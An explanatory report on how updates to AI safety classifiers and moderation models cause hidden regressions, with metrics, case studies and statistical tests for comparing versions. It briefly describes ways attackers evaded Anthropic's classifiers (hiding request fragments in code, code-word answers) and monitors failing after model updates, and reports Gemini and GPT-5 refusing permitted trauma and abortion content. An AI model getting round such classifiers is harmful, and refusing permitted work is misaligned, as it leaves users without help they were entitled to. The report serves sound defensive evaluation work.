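# Hidden regressions when safety classifiers are updated

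## What safety classifiers do and what changes when one is updated

A safety classifier is a model that labels or scores text or images as harmful or not. Companies use safety classifiers to screen the prompts people send to an AI system, the system's responses, and users' posts on a platform. These classifiers can serve as guardrails, moderation models or monitors. Usually one organisation, the provider, trains and releases the classifier, and another, the deployer, builds it into its own product. Sometimes one company does both, as Anthropic does when it uses its own classifiers with its Claude models.

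Providers replace safety classifiers from time to time. A new version can perform better on average and still miss harmful material that the old one caught, block material that the old one allowed, or give different scores to the same text. Engineers call it a regression when the new version does worse at something the old version did correctly.

### From input to action

*Moderation & Guardrailing*, the French AI company Mistral's guide to its moderation service, gives an example of how a classifier's scores are used. The classifier gives a piece of text a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, and flags the text in any category where the score is at or above a threshold set by the deployer. The text in the example scores 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm, and the threshold for both is 0.1. The classifier therefore flags it only for sexual content, and the service blocks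 the request and returns an error.

Blocking is one of several actions a deployer can take when a classifier flags a request. OpenAI's moderation guide also suggests routing a request to review or intervening with the accounts behind flagged content, and it advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that flagged biology requests to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, go to a less capable model. A deployer can also use one score to trigger two actions, such as human review from 0.5 and blocking from 0.9.

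Some providers offer levels instead of raw numbers. The filters described in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* score both the probability and the severity of harm, divide each score into four levels from negligible to high, and let the deployer choose the level at which blocking starts. For text models in the Azure AI catalogue, Microsoft filters anything at medium severity or above by default.

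### Three designs

A dedicated classifier learns from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional procedure, in which people collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a written policy and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but the policy itself is never part of its input, so a change of policy means retraining. OpenAI's own moderation model is a classifier of this kind. Its taxonomy, the provider's list of harm categories and their definitions, has 13 entries, and its training data mix de-identified real traffic, expert labels and synthetic examples, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

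A prompted language model receives the policy with each piece of content it classifies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, so a developer can rewrite the policy and have a different classifier the same day. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that reasoning over every item takes time and computing power. Many prompted models return only a verdict, which leaves the deployer no threshold to adjust. Others return a score. One example is Shieldstral, which takes its policy as a question, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026).

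A probe is a small classifier that reads the embeddings of a larger model, called the backbone. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent an input. A chatbot already computes them to answer, so a probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe takes the embeddings X of all the tokens (word fragments) in a prompt from one middle layer of the backbone and reduces them to a single number f(X). It then adds a constant b and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ. It flags the prompt if σ(f(X) + b) exceeds a chosen threshold. The best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

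Production systems often combine these designs. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to a language model. The combination had a lower error than either one alone, though the error bars were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, in which a probe screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a second stage, where another probe and a fine-tuned language model produce a joint score. In a system like this, updating one component can change the decisions of the whole system.

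### Measuring a classifier on 1,000 items

Take 1,000 items that people have already labelled, 100 of them harmful, and run a classifier over them at a fixed threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags (here 80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Together, these two rates at the threshold in use are the classifier's operating point. Precision is the share of flags that are correct (80 of 125, or 64%).

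Precision depends on how common harm is. If only 10 items in 1,000 were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 8 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, and precision would fall to 14%. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA, uses public test sets that differ widely in how much harm they contain. Roughly 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, which is drawn from real chatbot traffic, are toxic, while 200 of the 450 hand-written prompts in XSTest are unsafe, so precision on one set is a poor guide to precision on the other.

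F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum. For the classifier in the table, F1 is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44, or 0.71. A second classifier that flagged 64 of the harmful items and 16 of the harmless ones would have 80% precision and 64% recall, which gives the same F1. But it would miss 16 more harmful items and wrongly flag 29 fewer harmless ones, so a children's service and a tool for crime novelists would not choose the same classifier. Artificial Analysis reports recall and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) alongside F1 for this reason.

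AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. The 1,000 items contain 90,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 means that the harmful item has the higher score in 85,500 of them. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, an update that halved every score would leave it unchanged, but a deployer with a threshold of 0.5 would then catch almost none of the harmful items.

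Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores, read as probabilities, match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the items it scores near 0.8 are harmful. If an update halves every score, the classifier still ranks items as well as before, but it is no longer well calibrated, even if it was before.

An operating point also applies only to a particular kind of traffic. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" in its native format. It flagged 85% of a curated set of violations at a false-positive rate of 9%, but 54% of a set of planted instructions meant to hijack an AI agent, at a false-positive rate of 10%. The classifier was the same in both tests, so a deployer who relies on published figures needs to know what items they were measured on.

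### What an update can change

The most familiar kind of update retrains a model on new data, which changes its weights. In March 2026 the security company Lakera, which sells a detector for attacks on AI systems, released a prompt-injection model retrained on new attack variants and a moderation model that incorporated customer feedback. Lakera's *Container version* (2026) describes each change in one line. The code around a model can also change. In an earlier release, Lakera (2026) changed how its software decodes text before classification and removed common phrases from a whitelist. Either change can reverse a decision even if the weights stay the same.

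An update may also change the taxonomy. Mistral's 2024 moderation model had one category for dangerous and criminal content. According to Mistral's page on that model, its successor, mistral-moderation-2603, splits this category in two and adds one for jailbreaking, meaning prompts intended to bypass a model's safety rules. A threshold that a deployer tuned for the combined category has no exact equivalent in the new model.

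Language-model classifiers depend on a prompt template, the fixed text into which the software inserts each item. Artificial Analysis published the templates it used. One of NVIDIA's lists 23 categories of harm, including a catch-all "Other", while another lists 22 and has no catch-all. For these classifiers, editing the template or the policy amounts to an update, whoever makes the change.

An update can also change the score scale. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced scores that would more accurately represent the probability of a violation. That is an improvement, but a score of 0.4 from the new model does not mean the same thing as 0.4 from the old one. The same release brought a new base model, image input, two new categories and better coverage of languages other than English, so a deployer who saw a decision change could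 not easily tell which of these caused it. OpenAI and Mistral both warn that custom policies built on category scores may need recalibration, an adjustment of scores or thresholds, as the underlying model improves.

Default thresholds can change even if the scores don't. Google's *Safety settings* gives "off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. An earlier copy of the page gave "block none" for newer stable models and "block some" for the rest. A deployer who never chose a value and moved from one of the older models to a current one would have lost the filter. According to Google Cloud, "off" also returns no safety ratings on its platform, so the deployer has no scores to log.

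The last case applies only to probes. The probe stays the same, but the backbone changes, and so do the embeddings that the probe reads. A team that updates only its chatbot may therefore not realize that it has also changed its safety classifier. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes on two open models and then updated the models. Compressing the weights to lower precision did little harm, with AUROC falling by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning the backbone caused a drop of that size in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate failed after the update in 6 of 18 comparisons.

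### Pinned versions and "latest" names

Whether a deployer notices an update depends partly on which model name its code uses. A pinned version is a named release that does not change, while a "latest" name is an alias that the provider redirects to newer releases. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists one of each, omni-moderation-latest and omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and describes the dated snapshot as a way to keep behaviour consistent. Because the page lists only one snapshot, both names presumably refer to the same model until OpenAI redirects the alias.

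Some deployers use the moving name without having chosen it. *OpenAI Moderation* (2026), a documentation page for mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, lists omni-moderation-latest as the default. Oracle has let customers choose a guardrails version since May 2026. According to Oracle's *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026), a customer can request version 1.0.1, for instance, or leave the field empty and get whatever version is the default.

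Deployers can delay an update by pinning a classifier version, but how long they can do so varies. Oracle marks each version as active, deprecated or retired, and Mistral deprecated its 2024 model on March 31, 2026. Google Cloud does not update its configurable filters for a Gemini model that is already released, but it may change them for the next one, so a deployer who moves to the new model also gets any filter changes. Classifiers built into a hosted model are the hardest to pin. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes any score for Fable 5 with its classifiers turned on as a moving target, because Anthropic can retune them at any time.

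### Why providers keep updating

Never updating a classifier also carries risk, because the traffic changes and attackers in particular adapt. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Attackers could scatter fragments of a harmful request through a block of computer code for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in code words that look harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. A redesigned classifier that judges the answer together with the question cut the rate of serious breaches in testing by about half.

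Developers sometimes come under sudden pressure to update a classifier. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning of it. Within weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is a regression for a deployer with a coding product, although Anthropic disclosed it.

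One reason to update a classifier is that it blocks too many harmless requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out benign uses, generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Developers also update classifiers when policies change for other reasons or when products reach new countries. OpenAI's 2024 model scored higher in Spanish, German and Chinese than its predecessor had in English. A deployer who stayed on the older model to avoid regressions would have kept its weaker performance in those languages.

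Updates are therefore necessary, but they are hard to judge. Recall, F1 and AUROC each summarize performance on a test set as one number, so comparing these scores between versions shows only the overall change. A deployer depends on particular decisions. For example, a threat that a moderator escalated last month should still be flagged, and a nurse's question about a fatal dose should still be allowed. The new version can get either one wrong and still score higher overall because of gains elsewhere. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for an item that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. OpenAI reported that its 2024 model improved on the old one by 42% in a test of 40 languages and did better in 98% of them. That leaves about one language with no improvement, and the 42% figure is irrelevant to a deployer whose users write in it.

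## Finding what depends on the current version

Before accepting a new version, a deployer needs to know what relies on the old one. These dependencies can include a threshold in a configuration file, which is easy to find, and the number of moderators on a shift, which doesn't appear in the code. One way to list them is to trace the output from each line of code that calls the classifier, through the product, to the people who act on it.

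### Following the output

The list of dependencies begins with the model name in each call. A company may call the same classifier under different names from a chat product, a comment form and a nightly batch job. The deployer should record both the name its code requests and the version the provider reports in its response, because the two can differ. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked nine companies that sell access to their own AI models. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented names that customers could pin, and only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently referred to. The study covered AI models in general, although its definition of a silent update includes an undisclosed change to a safety classifier.

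If the provider retires a classifier name, calls to it fail and errors appear in the logs. Depending on the code around the call, the product may then block everything or let everything through. A deployer should find out which its product does before the retirement date.

Custom thresholds also depend on the current version. They are in the product's code, and often in alert rules and analysts' queries too, so searching for the name of the score field will find more of them than searching for the number. When the score scale changes, every threshold produces a new operating point, and the deployer first sees a jump or a drop in daily flags. A drop is easier to miss because it can look like a quiet week.

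Code that refers to harm categories by name can also break. If a provider renames or splits a category, as Mistral did, code that looks for the old name finds no score. Some programs then stop with an error, while others treat the missing score as zero and let the item through. If the provider adds a category, code with a fixed list ignores it. In 2024 OpenAI added two categories, one for advice on wrongdoing (OpenAI's example is "how to shoplift") and one for wrongdoing that includes violence. A deployer who checked only the old categories would have seen no difference, but one who relied on the overall "flagged" field could have started blocking questions about shoplifting.

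Code that treats every score of 0 as "safe" is wrong. According to OpenAI, the current model returns 0 for hate and harassment when it receives an image without text, because it doesn't check images for those categories. A separate field in the response lists the kinds of input that each score covers.

Deployers who choose a level of blocking instead of a numerical threshold should record the level for every category, including those they never set, because defaults can change. They should also know which protections they can't adjust. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, Gemini has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, but also built-in protections that no setting turns off. If a setting stops working as it did, users see refusals or empty replies. Logs record these blocks differently, even across one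 company's products. Google's Firebase software marks a response that a filter stopped with the finish reason "SAFETY", while another Google interface returns an HTTP 400 error with the code "safety", so code written to detect one will miss the other.

Many products keep the scores after making a decision. *Discourse Google Perspective API* describes a plugin for the forum software Discourse that can score a forum's existing posts for toxicity and save each result with the post. If the provider changes the model partway through, the database will hold scores from two versions that look the same. This distorts anything that compares old posts with new ones, such as a monthly toxicity chart or a list of repeat offenders. The deployer may notice a sudden change in the chart at the time of the update. Saving the date and model version with each score lets the deployer separate them later.

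Test results also depend on the classifier version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an audit made before a provider replaced a model no longer describes the model in use, and nothing in the audit shows that it is out of date. A deployer who approved a classifier based on a bias test should therefore list that test as a dependency.

The remaining dependencies are people, such as the moderators who review flagged items. A deployer hires enough moderators to handle a certain number of flags. If each item takes a minute, 10 flags a day take ten minutes and 1,000 take almost 17 hours. When flags increase, a backlog forms and moderators may reach urgent cases late. When flags fall, moderators have less to do, and their managers may see this as an improvement.

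Users also get used to what a classifier allows. A counsellor may have planned an interview around a tool that accepts descriptions of abuse, and searching the code won't reveal that dependence. The deployer has to ask support staff and major customers which kinds of content must get through and which must not. If an update breaks one of these expectations, the deployer usually finds out when someone complains or a customer leaves.

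### OpenAI's move to a new moderation model

OpenAI's replacement of text-moderation with omni-moderation shows how an improvement can invalidate custom thresholds. When OpenAI launched the new model on September 26, 2024, it promised better accuracy and scores that would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". That promise of consistency did not cover the switch from the old model, which changed the score scale. Deployers can't rely on it to keep a threshold valid through later updates either, because scores can be more consistent than before and still move. OpenAI's guide still includes the recalibration warning.

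According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI notified developers of the old model's shutdown on April 28, 2025, and shut it down on October 27, 2025. The shutdown covered the pinned version, text-moderation-007, as well as the aliases text-moderation-stable and text-moderation-latest, so pinning gave nobody extra time. Because OpenAI did not redirect text-moderation-latest to the new model, every deployer had to change the name in its code. However, both models were available for 13 months, long enough to run the same traffic through each.

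One developer, adharbertwork, tried the switch shortly before the shutdown and described the result on OpenAI's community forum in *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*. The developer was checking a few thousand items a day with custom thresholds meant to make the old model less sensitive. The old model flagged about 10 items a day, while the new one flagged about 1,000, which the developer also described as almost half of the items. Raising the thresholds did not solve the problem.

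Another user replied that the scale had changed and that developers would have to set their thresholds again. As a stopgap, the user suggested flagging an item only if it exceeded the developer's threshold and OpenAI had also flagged it. This would reduce the excess flags, but it could let through some items that OpenAI had flagged.

This is a single user's report, and nobody in the thread posted scores or checked which flags were right. Some of the extra 990 items may have been harmful content that the old model had let through under its lenient thresholds. Raising the thresholds also made oddly little difference, perhaps because the code was reading OpenAI's own yes-or-no flag, which a custom threshold doesn't affect, though this is unclear from the thread. The developer found the problem in a test while the old model was still running, but a deployer who changed the model name and went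 live without testing would have found it in the review queue.

### Gemini and the apps for trauma survivors

Unlike OpenAI's customers, who had to act to get the new model, some of Google's customers were switched to one automatically. On May 6, 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the name of the previous preview, dated March 25, to the new version. Kilpatrick (2025) announced the redirect in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a post on Google's developer blog, and told developers they didn't need to do anything to use the improved model. The post described gains in coding and did not mention safety filters or refusals.

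Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* describes apps by Jack Darcy, an Australian developer, that helped victims of sexual violence turn their accounts into structured reports for legal use. Therapists, social workers and government agencies used the apps. Darcy said that after Google updated Gemini, the model refused this material even though the apps' settings allowed it. Some users got stuck during intake interviews with clients. InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, began telling users that their experiences were too explicit to process. Google said it knew of the report but gave no cause.

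Google hasn't given a cause, so outsiders can't tell which of several changes blocked the apps. Google may have changed the filter, a safety classifier. It may have trained the new model itself to refuse more often, in which case the classifier was not at fault. The redirect may also have given the apps a different model from the one they requested, possibly along with either of the other changes.

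The public accounts suggest different causes. A post on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, apparently by the same developer, says that with every filter off the model still refused to help or produced empty boilerplate. That sounds more like the model refusing than a filter blocking, since a filter normally withholds the text. But Techzine describes the system automatically blocking content. The forum post also names the May version, so the developer may have been requesting that version directly, in which case the redirect was not involved.

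Logging the finish reason and the version field would have narrowed this down. The finish reason shows whether a filter blocked the response or the model wrote a refusal, and the version field shows whether the request was redirected to another version. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on the same forum, one developer spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code before finding that the responses named the May version instead of the March version they had requested.

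Other developers in the thread found that Google had redirected the name on only one of its two services. On Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, the March name still seemed to lead to the March model. To check, they sent requests to both dated names with a fixed random seed and the temperature at zero, settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible. The responses had completely different text, token counts and probabilities. A developer who knew what had changed could therefore have moved an affected app to Vertex AI and kept the old behaviour for a while.

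One forum user defended Google by noting that the model was a preview intended for testing, not production. Google can also retire previews quickly. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025) set June 19 as the retirement date for the May version, about six weeks after its release, and a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirmed that Google had redirected that name as well. A deployer who finds a preview name in production code should expect another change soon, even if the name contains a date.

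### Perspective API and published toxicity scores

Stored scores caused problems in an older case, that of Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored text for toxicity since 2017. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, and users could not pin a version. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service.

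*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how Perspective's toxicity scores had changed on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The dataset's creators had scored the text before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues scored it again in February 2023 and counted a prompt as toxic if its score was above 0.5. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

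Many of the lost flags look like corrected mistakes. The largest fall in score, from 0.87 to 0.01, was for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club. The start of a sentence defining arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several of the prompts whose scores rose most contain compound swear words that the old version had missed. But these examples come from the ten largest changes in each direction, and nobody labelled all 10,000 prompts to see how many were harmless. The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that lost their flags, which could mean that the new version had stopped flagging harmless mentions of race and sex, or that it was missing abuse.

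Old and new Perspective scores were no longer comparable, and published rankings had mixed them. HELM, a public benchmark, had ranked 37 language models partly by the share of their outputs that Perspective scored as toxic, and it kept each model's original scores as it added new models. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

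Research on making language models less toxic had a similar problem. Researchers proposing a new method often copied older methods' results from earlier papers and scored only their own outputs. Because later versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, the new method could look better than it was. Rescoring UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, cut its expected maximum toxicity, which reflects the worst of 25 outputs for each prompt, from 33.2% to 23.6%. Rescoring the older methods too made UDDIA look more toxic relative to them than in the published comparison. The researchers who did the rescoring found no announcement that explained the change, and Jigsaw had told users that it could not notify them of every update.

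Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the control scores have changed. A deployer can do the same on a schedule, and a few hundred texts would be enough to reveal a change as large as the one in Perspective.

Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old text or check a published score. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Deployers can compare a replacement against these scores, but the scores don't show which threshold to use. Researchers often turned Perspective's scores into yes-or-no labels at thresholds such as 0.7 without reporting which threshold they used,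 and companies may not have documented theirs any better.

### Which errors come to light

In the OpenAI and Gemini cases, the new version blocked or flagged more content, and developers noticed quickly. In the Perspective case, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by almost half, and researchers discovered the size of the change when they rescored a dataset more than two years old. Many of the lost flags were probably mistakes, so the case doesn't clearly show missed harm, but it does show that many flags can disappear without anyone complaining.

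People usually complain about an error only when they know it happened and want it fixed. Someone whose harmless request is blocked therefore has reason to complain, while someone who gets a chatbot's help with a crime has little reason to. Missed harm is easier to see on a social platform, where the target of an abusive post can report it, though only after reading it.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe a similar difference in how people have discovered moderation errors. Mothers objected when platforms removed breastfeeding images, and artists protested when platforms banned them because their work resembled AI-generated art. People have mostly found missed harm in AI systems by looking for it, through benchmarks, audits and deliberate attacks.

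Deployers can also look for changes themselves, but their choice of test items limits what they find. Dai and colleagues built a system that repeatedly submits Wikipedia text on 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation service and to several language models. It detected changes that no company had announced. In September 2025, for example, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion. Because nearly all of the text is harmless, the system can detect extra blocking but reveals little about harmful content that gets through, so a control set needs harmful items as well.

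Counting flags can also miss a regression. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 80 of 100 harmful items and 45 of 900 harmless ones. Suppose a new version flags 70 harmful items and 55 harmless ones. The total is again 125, so the dashboard looks the same and the moderators are as busy as before, but ten more harmful items get through. Moderators may notice that more of the flags are wrong, but they won't see the missed items, which are among the 875 that nobody reviews. If they checked 100 of those at random, they would expect to find about two harmful items before the update and three after it, a difference too small to notice.

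*DriftGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real comments, although the comments changed rather than the classifier. Attacks on people's identity became about three percentage points more common, and the estimated risk of missing toxic comments rose. The average toxicity score and the share of comments predicted to be toxic hardly changed, so a deployer watching only those two figures would have seen nothing wrong. For each dependency on the list, the deployer should therefore save some examples of harm that the current version catches, because users are unlikely to report the harm if the next version misses it.

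## Comparing the two versions item by item

To find out what an update breaks, a tester runs both versions on the same labelled items, with each version at the threshold the deployer would use, and compares their verdicts on each item. This identifies the items that only the old version gets right (negative flips) and those that only the new version gets right (positive flips).

The test should include the harmful items that the old version caught and the deployer saved, but these aren't enough. The old version got every one of them right, so the new version can only match it or do worse. A fair comparison also needs harmful items that the old version missed, as well as harmless items.

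### The negative flip rate

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate (NFR) for image classifiers. It is the share of all test items that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong:

NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1(old version right and new version wrong)

N is the number of items, and 1(...) equals 1 for an item that meets the condition and 0 otherwise.

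Let a be the number of items that both versions get right, b the number of negative flips and c the number of positive flips. The old version's accuracy is (a + b)/N and the new version's is (a + c)/N, so

change in accuracy = (c − b)/N

The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy can stay the same whether there are no flips or five hundred of each kind.

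The error rates of the two versions set limits on the NFR. Every negative flip is an error by the new version, so the NFR can't exceed the new version's error rate. If the new version makes more errors than the old one, the NFR must be at least the difference between the two error rates. If it makes the same number or fewer, the NFR can be as low as zero.

These limits can be far apart. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, so the NFR could have been anything from 0% to 21.7%. The copies differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies an NFR of about 5.2% if the flips were evenly split. Regressions can also occur when accuracy improves a lot. Going from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to the much more accurate ResNet-152 produced an NFR of about 3%.

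Published rates don't all use the same denominator. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the items that the old version got right instead of by all items, which gives a higher rate for the same flips.

### An update that changes no headline metric

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless items, the old and new versions each miss 200 harmful items and wrongly block 180 harmless ones. But the new version misses 90 harmful items that the old one caught, and it blocks 120 harmless items that the old one passed.

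| | Both right | Only old right | Only new right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 710 | 90 | 90 | 110 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 8,700 | 120 | 120 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Total | 9,410 | 210 | 210 | 170 | 10,000 |

Both versions have a recall of 80%, a false-positive rate of 2%, a precision of 82%, an F1 of 0.81 and an accuracy of 96.2%, and both flag 980 items. The NFR is only 2.1% (210 in 10,000), but the new version misses 90 of the 800 harmful items that the old one caught, or 11%.

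If the two versions made their errors independently within each class, the new version would miss 20% of the 800 harmful items that the old one caught (160) and block 2% of the 8,820 harmless items that the old one passed (about 176). These flips would be 3.4% of all items, compared with 2.1% in the example. The two versions in the example therefore share more of their errors than they would if the errors were independent, as one would expect if they learned from similar data.

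Yan and colleagues make a similar adjustment with their relative NFR, which divides the NFR by the product of the old version's accuracy and the new version's error rate. In the example, this gives 57%, calculated over all items together instead of separately for each class. When they trained the same small image classifier twice on the same images, the relative NFR was 30%.

### Why missed harm and wrongful blocks need separate figures

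Very different updates can have the same NFR. Suppose the new version had newly missed 190 harmful items and newly blocked 20 harmless ones, with total errors in each class unchanged. The NFR would still be 2.1% and the headline metrics would be the same, but the new version would miss 24% of the harmful items the old one caught. With 30 newly missed and 180 newly blocked, it would miss 4% of them.

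The NFR also depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, which is a tenth in the example. If only 1% were harmful and each version behaved exactly as before within each class, 10,000 items would contain 9 newly missed harmful items and 132 newly blocked harmless ones. The NFR would fall from 2.1% to 1.4%, although the new version would still miss 11% of the harmful items the old one caught.

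A tester should report newly missed harm as a share of the harm that the old version caught (90 of 800), and newly blocked harmless items as a share of the harmless items it passed (120 of 8,820, or 1.4%). Whoever approves the release decides how much of each to accept. A regression in one language or category may still not show in either figure.

The counts should appear next to the percentages, because harmful items are often few. With 90 lost out of 800, the 95% confidence interval for the true loss runs from about 9% to 14%. With 9 lost out of 80, the same percentage, it runs from about 6% to 20%. The choice of test items can also affect the result. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), drawing a different split between training and test data moved the measured rate of changed predictions by up to 5.6 percentage points.

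### Flips that come from retraining alone

Some flips would occur even if the provider retrained the classifier without deliberately changing anything. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs of the same procedure produce models that disagree on some items. Researchers call the share of items on which two models disagree "prediction churn".

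*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) measured churn between training runs of image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, models with 94% accuracy disagreed on 5.7% of images. On ImageNet, which is harder, models with 76% accuracy disagreed on 15.2%. Fixing the random choices made in training removed the churn on ordinary processors. On graphics processors, which most AI developers use, models still disagreed on 3.7% of the CIFAR-10 images, because the hardware does not perform calculations identically every time.

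Toxicity classifiers behave the same way. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 copies whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. On average, two copies disagreed on 8.3% of the test items, and the 35 copies were not unanimous on 34%. For a second classifier, the figures were 6.9% and 24%.

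If two copies are equally accurate and there are only two labels, half of their disagreements are negative flips. So swapping one of the first classifier's copies for another would give an NFR of about 4%, twice the figure in the 10,000-item example. The rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower, because the test sets were hard. The published model was right on 83% of one set and only 58% to 68% of each of the other three.

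A provider can measure this noise floor by retraining the old version with a new seed and counting the flips. If the actual update produces about as many, the new data or policy is probably not the main cause. This helps the provider decide what to fix, but a threat that gets through because of a random seed still does as much damage as one that gets through because of bad training data. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) proves that all models from the same randomised training procedure have the same expected churn against a later model. The provider therefore can't expect to reduce churn by starting from a different retrained copy, and would have to change how it trains.

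Deployers usually can't retrain a classifier, but they can run the same version twice. This matters most for classifiers built on language models, whose answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged Llama 3.1 model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to 2.4–2.8%. Rounding errors that build up as the model writes cause these differences, so a one-word safety verdict may vary less.

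Repeated runs also reveal changes that a single run misses. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, with some randomness in the answers. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher overall, but it improved on 11.0% of the questions by more than the noise could explain and got worse on 10.3%.

Cacioli then compared these results with a single run of each model at a temperature of zero. A quarter of the flips in the single run were on questions with no reliable change, and the single run missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. Cacioli estimated that three runs per item would have been enough for a reliability of 0.90. The questions covered physics and law rather than moderation decisions, but a deployer with a prompted classifier could use the same method with little computation.

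### McNemar's test

When the numbers of negative and positive flips differ, the tester needs to know whether chance could explain the difference. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this in 1947. It ignores the items on which the versions agree and uses only b and c:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If neither version is better, this value approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact, one-sided version of the test for detecting a decline. If the versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be negative as positive, so the test computes the probability that a fair coin tossed b + c times lands heads at least b times.

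Suppose a new version misses 90 harmful items that the old one caught and catches 60 that the old one missed. Recall on 1,000 harmful items falls from 80% to 77%. McNemar's statistic is 30² / 150, or 6.0, and the exact test gives a probability of about 0.9% that chance alone would produce a drop at least this large. A tester who treated the two recalls as if they came from separate sets of items would get a probability of about 5% and might attribute the drop to chance. The paired test is more sensitive because both versions are tested on the same easy and hard items.

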